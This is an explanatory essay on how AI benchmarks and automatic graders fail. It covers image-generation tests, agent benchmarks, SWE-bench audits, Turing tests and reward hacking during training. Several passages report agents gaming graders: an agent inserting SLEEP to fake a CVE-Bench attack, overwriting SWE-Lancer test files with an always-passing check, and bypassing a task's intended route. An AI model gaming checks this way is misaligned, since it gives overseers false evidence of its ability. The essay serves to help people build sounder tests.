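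Constant error rates don't explain every model's score, though. People judged Qwen-Image and Gemini almost equally accurate, yet GenEval scored Gemini six points lower, so its error rate must depend on something about the pictures themselves. Kamath and colleagues also tested VQAScore with three versions of the vision-language model Qwen-VL, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each version separated correct from incorrect pictures well for image models older than itself, and less well for newer ones. Soft-TIFA lost less accuracy on newer models, possibly because small questions are easier to answer about an unfamiliar kind of picture. Kamath and colleagues warn that it could still drift over a longer period.

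Their replacement benchmark, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with three to ten atoms each, 100 for each length. It uses 40 objects, half of them from outside COCO, and adds materials, patterns, verbs such as "chasing", and numbers up to seven. One ten-atom prompt describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. People checked each atom individually in half of the pictures. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the best strict score, 35.8%, although it got 85.3% of the atoms right. Without rewriting, the best strict score was Gemini's 31.0%. The recent models were good at drawing the right objects but had trouble with counts, positions and verbs, and they hardly ever got everything right on the longest prompts.

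This benchmark doesn't treat "a" as an atom, so an image with several green sheep can still pass its checklist.

### Making the grader show its evidence

A vision-language model may miscount for the same reason that an image model draws the wrong number, and asking it "are there 23 dice?" doesn't show how it got its answer. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) therefore makes the grader mark up the picture before it gives a verdict. The benchmark has 801 difficult prompts, including one for 23 dice that add up to 131 and one for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun.

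Each prompt comes with its own grading program, which Claude Opus 5 wrote under human instructions. For the dice, it works like this:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers easy questions, such as whether there are many dice and whether their top faces are visible. A single "no" gives the picture zero.
2. For the hard questions, the grader draws a box around each die. Gemini checks whether the boxes are right, and the grader tries again if they aren't. For the compass, it draws a line through the needle and an outline around the sun.
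3. The grader writes down the position of each box and the number on each die.
4. An ordinary program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. For the compass, it calculates whether the line meets the sun.
5. If the grader can't produce reliable marks within its allowed attempts, it withholds the task and leaves it out of the score.

Alongside the strict score there is a relaxed score, which gives each hard question a weight and allows partial credit.

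To test the grader, Hu and colleagues had 41 people answer 365 of its questions, with three people answering each question. On 117 questions that needed marks on the picture, a vision-language model asked directly agreed with the majority of people 68.4% of the time. With the marks, agreement rose to 91.5%. This comparison is the best argument for the method because the pictures and questions were the same both times. However, grading one picture takes an average of 59.5 calls to a vision-language model.

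Hu and colleagues also replaced Gemini with two OpenAI models and found that any two of the three agreed on more than 96% of the questions. In *MDMR-Bench*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that model graders agree with each other much more on yes-or-no checklists than on overall scores. Such agreement shows that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of grader, but two graders can make the same mistake, so agreement between them can't replace a comparison with people.

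Leaving out pictures that the grader can't mark up is more honest than guessing, but it affects the scores. The weaker a model was, the more of its pictures the grader failed to mark up (the rank correlation with the strict score was −0.92). Some of those pictures are fine but have overlapping objects. Others contain unreadable text or the wrong objects, and leaving them out raises the score. The weak models are therefore probably even further behind than the gap in scores. METR's estimates had a similar problem when METR dropped the runs in which a model cheated.

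The scores are low by design, because Hu and colleagues tried the prompts on five image models and kept the ones that most of the models did poorly on. This may have lowered the scores of those five in particular, which include GPT-Image-2 but not its successor GPT-Image-2.5 or Google's Nano Banana Pro. Some of the improvement from GPT-Image-2 (10.2% strict) to GPT-Image-2.5 (14.9%) may therefore come from how the prompts were selected.

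### Which ability a score measures

Nano Banana Pro scored highest among image models working from the original prompts, at 23.9% strict and 40.0% relaxed. Two other kinds of system did better. In *prompt rewriting*, a language model adds detail to the prompt before the image model draws, and the grader still compares the picture with the original prompt. Hu and colleagues also tested language models that write code to draw the picture, without using an image model. The last two columns of the table give strict scores on tasks with a hidden calculation, such as the dice, and on tasks about space and perspective.

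| System | Strict | Relaxed | Hidden calculation | Space and perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 29.6% | 6.5% | 18.4% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by PromptEnhancer-32B | 15.1% | 28.4% | 15.2% | 8.9% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 12.5% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 40.0% | 38.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing code | 37.5% | 52.4% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
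| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.5% | 56.1% | 58.4% | 26.7% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, the strict score of GPT-Image-2.5 more than doubled. A second run with the original prompts scored 14.2%, so chance can't explain the increase. Most likely, the language model did the reasoning. It can work out and list 23 numbers that add up to 131, and then the image model only has to draw them. Hidden calculations and text improved the most. Spatial tasks didn't improve, perhaps because it is hard to describe correct perspective in words.

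The 14.9% measures how well GPT-Image-2.5 handles these prompts by itself. The 33.0% is just as valid, but it measures GPT-Image-2.5 together with GPT-5.6 Sol, and much of the increase comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who wants a correct picture will care more about the 33.0%, but a claim that image models have learned to reason about a scene should cite the 14.9%.

Rewriting the prompt can also help when there is nothing to calculate. In the GenEval audit, it raised Flux.1-dev's human-judged score from 73.1 to 95.3, on prompts as plain as "a photo of a red bicycle". A longer description may be closer to the captions an image model learned from. In that case, the model could already draw the scene, and its score on the short prompts included some false failures.

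GPT-6 Astra's 40.5% measures reasoning and programming. A program that places 23 dice by their coordinates will draw the right number, so the result is almost no evidence of whether an image model can count. Both language models also had internet access, which may have helped with questions of fact. Astra's pictures were plainer, and another model rated their visual appeal 4.61 out of ten, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5's. The grader's reliability on pictures drawn by code is also uncertain, because in the published checks Hu and colleagues compared it with people only on pictures from image models. Clean shapes drawn by code may be easier to mark up than painted ones.

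The same question about retries applies to EPIC, which uses up to 32 calls to an image model per prompt. It raised a FLUX.2 model's Soft-TIFA score on GenEval 2 from 34.2% to 71.5%. These scores are geometric means, so they aren't comparable with the human strict score of 35.8%. On DrawBench, people compared EPIC's images with those from four other methods, including a single attempt by the same model, and showed no significant preference in accuracy or quality. DrawBench uses different prompts, so this result doesn't disprove the gain on GenEval 2, but the gain may not carry over to ordinary requests.

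### Choosing a grader

The choice of grader depends mainly on what the prompt asks for. A detector with rules takes few resources to run and suits common objects in photographs, while marks on the picture and a program are a good choice for counts or angles. People are still the safest choice for actions. Kamath and colleagues found that vision-language models were stricter than people about verbs. According to GPT-5.6 Sol, the checker inside EPIC recognised only 36.7% of correctly drawn actions and similar roles. The hat prompt includes such an action, because the man has to be looking at the cat.

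Testers should compare any automatic grader with human judgment on pictures from the models they are testing now. GenEval's 83% agreement with human judgment in 2023 did not show that it would grade Gemini's pictures accurately two years later. The sample should include pictures from every kind of system being compared, including any that draw with code.

The comparison should count false passes and false failures separately. Hu and colleagues published both numbers:

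| | Grader says yes | Grader says no |
|---|---|---|
| People say yes | 174 | 13 |
| People say no | 4 | 174 |

The grader accepted 4 of 178 wrong answers (2.2%) and rejected 13 of 187 correct ones (7.0%), so it is a little strict. Overall agreement was 95.3%. Agreement would have been the same if all 17 errors had been false passes, but the grader would then have accepted nearly 10% of the wrong answers.

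EPIC's checker is much stricter. When it accepts a detail, it is right 91.7% of the time, but it accepts only 61.8% of the details that are correct. That is tolerable in a system that redraws the image until the checks succeed, because a false failure usually leads only to another attempt. If a benchmark used this checker as its grader, a large share of correct pictures would fail, and a good image model would score poorly.

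## Trying out a test before using it

For two years, nobody published how many correct pictures GenEval was rejecting. A test writer can find many faults of this kind before release by running two trials on cases where the right result is already clear. The first trial gives the test to systems that plainly lack the ability, which should fail. The second scores correct work by capable systems or people, which should pass. The pass rate in each trial estimates one term of the ratio that determines how strongly a pass indicates the ability.

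### Two captions and two pictures

Winoground, the test that Marcus preferred to Alexander's bet, has part of the trial with weak systems built into its format. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, describe 400 items that four experts wrote by hand, each with two pictures and two reordered captions, such as "there are three people and two windows" and "there are two people and three windows". (The 1,600 items that Marcus mentioned are the four possible pairings of caption and picture in each of the 400.)

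A model gives every pairing of a caption C and a picture I a score s(C, I) for how well they match. If C₀ belongs with I₀, and C₁ with I₁, there are three ways to score an item:

text score: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁)

image score: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀)

group score: all four of these inequalities hold

The model has to pick the right caption for both pictures to get the text score, and the right picture for both captions to get the image score.

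| Score | Random scoring | Best model in 2022 | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 25% | 38.0% | 89.5% |
| Image | 25% | 20.5% | 88.5% |
| Group | 16.7% | 14.5% | 85.5% |

A model that scores pairings at random gets 25% on both the text score and the image score, because each requires two independent comparisons to be right, and each comparison has a 50% chance. The group score requires both correct pairings to score higher than both wrong ones. Only one of the six ways to choose the top two of four pairings meets that condition, so chance is one in six.

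A model that takes a shortcut does worse than one that guesses at random. If it ignores the pictures, it chooses the same caption for both, so it gets one picture wrong and its text score is zero. If it ignores word order, it can't distinguish the two captions, and all three scores are zero. This may help explain why so many of the models scored below chance. Most of the models had a group score of 0% on items whose two pictures came from the same photo shoot, and Thrush and colleagues conclude that these models chose the same picture, or the same caption, every time.

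The protection is weaker when the two captions use slightly different words. A model that ignores word order could still distinguish "presenting the watch" from "watching the present" because the words differ. This pair comes from a group of 26 items that includes some of the shortest and least compositional captions in the set. CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, had a text score of 31% overall but got 21 of these 26 right, one more than the crowd workers did.

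The crowd workers' results are also useful as a trial with capable subjects, because people understand word order and should pass. They mostly did, but their text score was only 59% on items that depend on subtle preferences of wording. One such item pairs the captions "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" and "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass". In one picture a child looks through the glass, and in the other the child holds it. All ten workers accepted the first caption for both pictures, which seems reasonable. Thrush and colleagues suspect that people would have done better if they had seen both captions and both pictures at once, instead of one pairing at a time.

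Models can fail an item for other reasons too. An analysis cited in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) found that 19.5% of Winoground's items need complex reasoning and that 12.5% have unusual or nearly ungrammatical captions. A model that handles word order well could fail those items, so a high score on Winoground is stronger evidence that a model has this ability than a low score is that it lacks it.

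### Models that never see the picture

Writing items by hand is slow, and several other tests of the same ability used programs to write part of each item. Each item had a picture, a right caption and one or more wrong captions, which a program made by replacing, swapping or shuffling words. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) checked whether these tests needed the pictures by giving the captions to two text-only models, Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a model that checks grammar. Each model chose the caption it scored highest.

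Vera beat all 17 versions of CLIP in the comparison on nine of ten tasks, although it had no access to the pictures. On one task with swapped words, it chose the right caption 70.8% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the best version of CLIP. Vera could do this because wrong captions such as "The grass is eating the horse" and "Books the looking at people are" can be rejected without a picture.

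Hsieh and colleagues then built a replacement in three stages:

1. They had ChatGPT write the wrong captions and told it that each one must be fluent and make sense. The older rules had turned bears that "play fight in the water" into bears that play fight in the soda. ChatGPT replaced the bears with a flock of ducks.
2. People removed wrong captions that were in fact right. If "a man and a child sitting on a sofa" becomes "a man and a girl", the new caption may still describe the picture.
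3. For each item, they calculated how much more plausible Vera found the right caption than the wrong one, and did the same with the grammar model. They then discarded items until every combination of gaps was as common as its mirror image. For each item where the right caption looks better by some margin, there is now another where the wrong caption looks better by about the same margin.

They also left out shuffled captions and captions with an added "no" or "not", since those are easy to spot even when written carefully. This left 7,512 items, each with two captions. People got 97% to 100% of them right, depending on the type, and the two text-only models got 49% to 50%. The best versions of CLIP did nearly as well as people when the wrong caption replaced an object with a new one (97%), but not when it swapped two objects (67%).

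The repair changed a conclusion drawn from the older tests. Researchers had been training versions of CLIP on additional wrong captions to improve their handling of composition. On items made by the old rules for replacing words, one such version scored 94.5%, almost as high as people and 17 points higher than a version with ordinary extra training. On the new items with replaced words, its advantage was 3.5 points. Most of the apparent progress seems to have been in spotting odd captions.

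The two text-only models score 50% because the third stage forces them down to chance. Their scores therefore show that the procedure worked, but not that the captions contain no other hints. A different text-only model might find some. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they dealt with only two kinds of bias and that others may remain. A writer who repairs a test this way should keep one weak model out of the repair and run it on the finished test.

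### An agent that does nothing

A test for agents can be tried on an agent that never acts, just as a test about pictures can be tried on a model that never sees them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, did this with τ-bench, the customer service test that introduced pass^k. An agent that returned only empty replies passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, on which an agent based on the language model GPT-4o had scored 35%.

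The loophole comes from the rule for impossible requests. τ-bench includes some, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, to see whether the agent recognises that it must refuse. The agent passes these tasks if it leaves the records unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes as well as one that looks up the ticket, reads the rules and refuses.

The GPT-4o agent may have earned its 35% on tasks that require action, which would make it more useful than an agent that does nothing, but the average score doesn't show which tasks it passed. If the report gave the score on impossible tasks separately, next to the do-nothing agent's 100%, readers could see that passing those tasks is weak evidence of ability.

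Zhu and colleagues turned this and similar cases into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist covers both whether a system can do the task only if it has the intended ability and whether the grader's verdict matches what the system did. One item requires the correct final state to be complex enough that trivial changes are unlikely to produce it. Others call for comparisons with baselines. When they applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, they found faults in the tasks of seven and in the grading of seven.

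Zhu and colleagues repaired their own benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites through known weaknesses. In one kind of attack, the attacker sends the database a command to sleep for a few seconds if the answer to a question is yes, and learns the answer from the delay. CVE-Bench counted the attack as a success if a SLEEP command appeared in the database's log. An agent could therefore pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in its request, even if the database never carried out the command. They report that this inflated performance by 32.5%, and they changed how the benchmark checks for the attack.

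They found another fault because agents did suspiciously well. The task was to make the website contact a forbidden server, and the agents passed every trial run. The agents could reach the server directly, without involving the website. Success rates fell by 10% after the server began to refuse direct requests.

The paired scoring that worked for top hats would probably help τ-bench too. The writer could match each impossible request with a similar-looking possible one, such as a change to a refundable ticket. An agent that never acts or one that grants every request would then score zero on these pairs.

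A do-nothing agent finds only the loopholes that take no effort to exploit. Other faults came to light when Zhu and colleagues considered agents that are more active but just as incapable:

| Benchmark | What the incapable agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|

| τ-bench, retail | copies the whole database into its reply | passes the 3.6% of tasks that look for a piece of text from the database |
| WebArena (using websites) | gives an empty reply when the expected answer is "N/A" | passes those tasks |
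| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | overwrites the test files with a check that always succeeds | can score 100% |

SWE-Lancer keeps its test files in a password-protected archive, but an agent can list or overwrite them without the password. This is tampering rather than loose wording, and testing the grader with an empty reply would not have revealed the problem. It makes sense to try at least one agent that does nothing, one that gives every possible answer, and one that attacks the grader.

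### A chatbot from the 1960s

In a Turing test, judges hold conversations by text and try to tell a machine from a person. In 2014 the organisers of one claimed that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, because it had convinced more than 30% of the judges that it was human after five minutes. The 30% comes from Alan Turing's 1950 forecast of what computers would achieve by the end of the century. A forecast is a poor basis for a threshold, because it doesn't measure how many judges a program without real conversational ability would convince.

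In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, convinced people that it was human 22% of the time, slightly more often than the best GPT-3.5 set-up (20%). Real people convinced their judges only 66% of the time. If ELIZA had a 22% chance with each of 30 judges, it would convince at least 30% of them about one time in five. The comparison with 2014 is rough because the judges and conditions were different, but reaching a threshold that ELIZA might reach by luck doesn't prove much.

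*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a harder format and included ELIZA as a check on the judges. Each judge messaged a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from a recruitment website, and the experiment produced 1,023 usable games. Some of the language models had only a short instruction to pass as human. Others were also told to play a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

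| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

A machine passes this test if judges can't reliably pick out the person, so careless judges make it easier to pass. If they all tossed a coin, every machine would score about 50%. The judges did better than that with ELIZA, recognising the person in 77% of its games. But if all their mistakes were unlucky guesses, they must have been guessing in about 46% of those games. Guessing can't explain GPT-4.5's score of 73%, however, because it would only produce a score of about 50%.

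GPT-4o can do many things that ELIZA can't, but without a persona it was no better at convincing judges. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it had a persona. The test evidently depends more on manner than on general intelligence. The judges' explanations also suggest this, since they most often mentioned the style of the writing or the flow of the conversation, and seldom knowledge or reasoning.

ELIZA was a good check on whether the judges were paying attention, but it lacks so many abilities that its failure doesn't show which of them the test requires. A weak system is most informative if it differs from the systems under test only in lacking the intended capability. For the hat prompt, a writer could give the same image model the words in alphabetical order: "a a a at cat hat looking man top wearing". The model can still draw everything in the scene, but it no longer has a sentence to follow.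 If the cat wears the hat in half of these pictures, a correct picture from the full sentence is only weak evidence that the model followed the sentence.

The number of tries also matters. If none of 20 pictures passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 pictures without a pass.

### Correct work that fails

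The simplest trial with correct work is to submit a solution known to be correct. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing a program that solves each task automatically. If its solution passes, the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one good answer. The program is worth rerunning from time to time, because tasks can stop working. OSWorld, a test of computer use, includes tasks on live websites, and 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks broke when the websites changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's measured success in that part of the test by 28 percentage points.

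But a grader that accepts one right answer may still reject others. This was the main flaw in SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report or request in an open-source Python project. The model is given the report and the code, and it passes if its changed code passes a set of hidden tests, which usually come from the project itself. The original programmers' solution passes these tests because they were written to accompany it.

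In 2024 OpenAI cleaned up the benchmark by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and 500 remained after the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

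The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In one, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, the labels for the kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests load a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions. A programmer who solves the problem correctly but gives the function another name will fail. In another, the original programmers had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function together. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the bug they were told about and failed because of the other two.

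OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Most of those models' remaining failures would then be due to flawed tests rather than a lack of ability.

This way of choosing problems is efficient for finding false failures, but it can't find false passes on problems that the model always solves. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents passing 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect code, and they report that 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard were wrong. If a tester removes only the false failures, scores will tend to rise whether or not the test has become more accurate. A fair audit therefore also needs a random sample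 of passes.

### The replacement had the same fault

OpenAI at first recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The audit began with an automatic filter, which examined the instructions, the hidden tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these two figures.

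The faults in both audits can be sorted by what they do to a correct or incomplete solution:

| Fault | OpenAI's categories | What goes wrong | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too loose | low-coverage tests | an incomplete fix passes | 4.1% of SWE-bench Pro according to the agents' review, 9.4% according to the engineers |
| Too narrow | narrow tests, later called overly strict | a correct fix fails because it differs in some detail the task didn't specify | 35.5% of the 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified |
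| Unclear | wide tests, later called underspecified prompts; misleading prompts | a fix that follows the description fails because the tests require something more or something different | 18.8% of the 138 problems (wide tests only) |

The remaining 5.1% of the 138 problems had other faults. Narrow tests and unclear descriptions can be hard to tell apart, because many can be fixed by changing either the test or the description. For example, the writer could name get_annotation in the description, so that the test that loads it is fair, or change the test to check only the finished diagram. The second repair is better if the aim is to test programming, since it leaves the model free to solve the problem in its own way, but the new test must be thorough enough to catch bad solutions. After either repair, the writer should run the trial with weak systems again.

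The 30% could be too low, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so nobody knows how many faults it missed. It could also be too high, because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, which may have made them readier to find something wrong, although OpenAI had them form an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. If OpenAI had also given them some unflagged tasks, it could have measured both kinds of error.

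*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an independent audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because the description is ambiguous or the tests are too narrow. That range doesn't include tests that are too loose. Without the low-coverage tests, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23% and 25%, so the audits roughly agree. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index before OpenAI's announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

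However, "broken" can't mean impossible, because models pass too many of these tasks. A score of 80.3% means a model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count of 249, it must have passed at least 105. Low-coverage tests can account for about 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. That leaves at least 26 tasks by the first count, or 36 by the second, that the model passed even though the tests were too narrow or the description was unclear.

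The model may have worked out the missing requirement from the surrounding code, as a good programmer sometimes can, or it may have remembered the original solution. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly require. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

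## What happens when models are trained or selected on the test

A trial run measures how often systems without the intended ability pass a test. That rate can rise later if developers train models on the test or release whichever version scores best on it. Both practices reward exploiting a gap in the wording, even one that hardly any system had exploited by accident.

Suppose a model is given the prompt for a cat in a top hat, and the pass condition doesn't forbid a second hat. The model puts hats on everybody in 1% of its pictures. The other 99% are attempts to follow the sentence, and 60% of those succeed. Nearly all the pictures that pass do follow the sentence, so the missing rule does almost no harm. Now suppose the developer keeps only the pictures that pass, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats this many times. Pictures with hats on everybody always pass, so each round multiplies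 their ratio to the attempts to follow the sentence by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

| Rounds of training | Pictures with hats on everybody | Pictures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% |
| 5 | 11% | 65% |
| 10 | 63% | 85% |
| 15 | 96% | 98% |

This calculation assumes that the model never gets better at following the sentence, yet the pass rate rises by 38 points. If training also raised the honest success rate towards 100%, the shortcut would lose its advantage and might stay rare. The result therefore depends a lot on whether the ability or the shortcut is easier to learn.

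### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimization breaks the relationship between a measure and the goal behind it. They often occur together:

| Kind | What breaks the relationship | Example with image models |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also chooses good luck | A developer scores 20 versions of a model and releases the winner, whose pictures happened to come out well that day |
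| Extremal | Optimization pushes pictures into a range where the old relationship no longer holds | People prefer slightly richer colours, so a grader rewards them, and a model trained on that grader makes colours garish |
| Causal | Whoever uses the measure changes it directly, and the goal doesn't follow | Large models tend to draw both better lighting and more accurate scenes, but training a small model on lighting leaves the hat on the wrong head |
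| Adversarial | Somebody with a different goal exploits the measure | A company that wants a high place on a leaderboard builds training data around the published prompts, the possibility that worried Marcus |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional effects the easiest to correct and compares them to drafting basketball players by height alone. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

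### How lucky the winner is

The regressional effect is also the easiest to calculate. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 1.2 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will overstate that version's ability by about 1.87 × 1.2 = 2.2 points.

A standard error of 1.2 points is realistic. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that figure for the image model FLUX.2-klein on GenEval 2, with four pictures for each of 400 prompts, and 0.6 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With only one picture per prompt, FLUX.2-klein's standard error doubles to 2.4.

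| Equally good versions | Winner's luck, standard error 0.6 | Standard error 1.2 | Standard error 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 points | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Papers on new image models often report gains of 2 or 3 points on the original GenEval, which is probably a little less noisy. If a model passes on 75% of GenEval's 2,212 pictures, random variation in generating them gives its score a standard error of at most about 0.9 points. The best of 20 equally good versions would then score up to 1.7 points too high. Even without selection, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to 1.3 points. Readers who don't know how many versions were compared can't tell how much of a 2-point gain is real.

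Real versions usually do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is deserved. If their true quality varies with standard deviation s and the scores have a standard error of e, then

expected real share of a lead over the average = s² / (s² + e²)

When s and e are both 1.2 points, half of the lead is real. When the versions differ less, so that s is 0.6 and e is still 1.2, only a fifth of the lead is real. The remedy is again to score the winner on new pictures, preferably for new prompts, since some of the old prompts may have happened to suit it.

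Selecting individual pictures can bring a real benefit. When Mun and colleagues used a vision-language model to pick the best of 32 pictures for each prompt, the GenEval 2 score rose from 34.2% to 41.6% with no change to the image model. The benchmark's own grader gave the final score, so chance errors in the vision-language model's judgments can't explain the gain.

### Training an image model on GenEval

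Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. This model turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps. Normally the starting noise determines every step, which leaves little to explore. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at each step, in a way that preserves the overall distribution of pictures. Training then repeats a loop:

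1. The model draws a group of pictures for one prompt, using 10 steps per picture instead of the usual 40.
2. GenEval's own object detector and colour check give each picture a reward. For counting, the reward is 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested. For position and colour, a picture earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right position or colour.
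3. The program works out how each picture compares with its group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It makes the steps that led to above-average pictures more likely and the others less likely. It also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model.

If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the pictures contain four, three, four and two, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 1 and 0.5. The advantages are about +0.9, −0.3, +0.9 and −1.5, so training favours the correct pictures and discourages the others, most strongly the one with two giraffes. The penalty in the last step, called KL regularization, grows with the square of the difference between the steps that the trained and original models would take.

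Liu and colleagues generated their training prompts from GenEval's templates and removed any that matched a test prompt or differed from one only in the order of the objects. After training, the model's GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. Position improved from 24% to 99%, counting from 50% to 95%, and two colours from 52% to 86%.

The penalty did not change the GenEval score, but it changed the pictures a lot. Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment with two other rewards, one for spelling the words on a sign correctly and one, PickScore, that predicts which pictures people prefer. They then used other automatic graders to score pictures for unrelated prompts. DeQA rates image quality and ImageReward predicts human preference, and higher is better on both.

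| Training reward | Penalty | Score on the training reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 63% → 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 63% → 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Spelling | no | 59% → 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Spelling | yes | 59% → 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

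Someone looking only at GenEval scores could not tell the damaged model from the undamaged one. The PickScore run without a penalty looks harmless even in this table, but its pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results. DeQA and ImageReward score one picture at a time, so they can't detect a loss of variety. The penalty also prevented this loss, but it slowed training, and Liu and colleagues still saw the model occasionally exploit the reward on certain prompts.

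The lost quality doesn't make GenEval's passes false, because an ugly picture of four giraffes is still a picture of four giraffes. But the score of 95% is suspicious because GenEval's detector misses some correctly drawn objects. As a result, even models whose pictures were nearly all correct scored well below 95% in the audit by Kamath and colleagues, and a model that had only learned to compose scenes would presumably be limited in the same way. Flow-GRPO's model probably also learned to draw objects in a way that this detector recognises. That reduces false failures, which is harmless in itself, but it means that part of the 32-point gain isn't an improvement in composition.

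Li and colleagues trained a newer model, Qwen-Image-2512, directly on GenEval's 553 prompts, and its score rose only from 73.9 to 75.8. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues trained for only four rounds and used feedback from a vision-language model instead of the detector. The gain may have been small because such feedback doesn't train an image model to suit the detector. There may also have been little left to correct, since an earlier Qwen-Image already made few real errors on this test.

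### Scores that rise while the pictures get worse

Passing an object detector's check is hard without drawing something like the object. Graders that predict human preference are easier to exploit, because they condense accuracy, layout and beauty into one number. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses *reward hacking* to mean training that exploits weaknesses in the reward, so that a model scores well but does badly at the real goal.

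In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a model trained on the preference grader HPSv2 kept gaining reward while its pictures became severely over-saturated at around step 160. With a different grader, UnifiedReward, the score rose quickly while the pictures drifted towards an unnatural dark style. These are extremal effects, and *Pref-GRPO* traces them partly to the advantage formula. If two pictures score 0.700 and 0.701, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. The model is then trained on differences that may only be quirks of the grader. The paper promotes its own remedy, which compares pictures in pairs, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that remedy.

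Tracking a second score that isn't used in training can give some warning. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) measured PickScore while training a model on another reward. Both scores rose at first, but later PickScore stagnated or fell while the training reward levelled off or fluctuated. The model had also begun to add people that prompts didn't ask for, and to draw in an anime style whenever the prompt didn't specify a realistic one. Many pass conditions would allow both habits, because the images still satisfy every word of the prompt.

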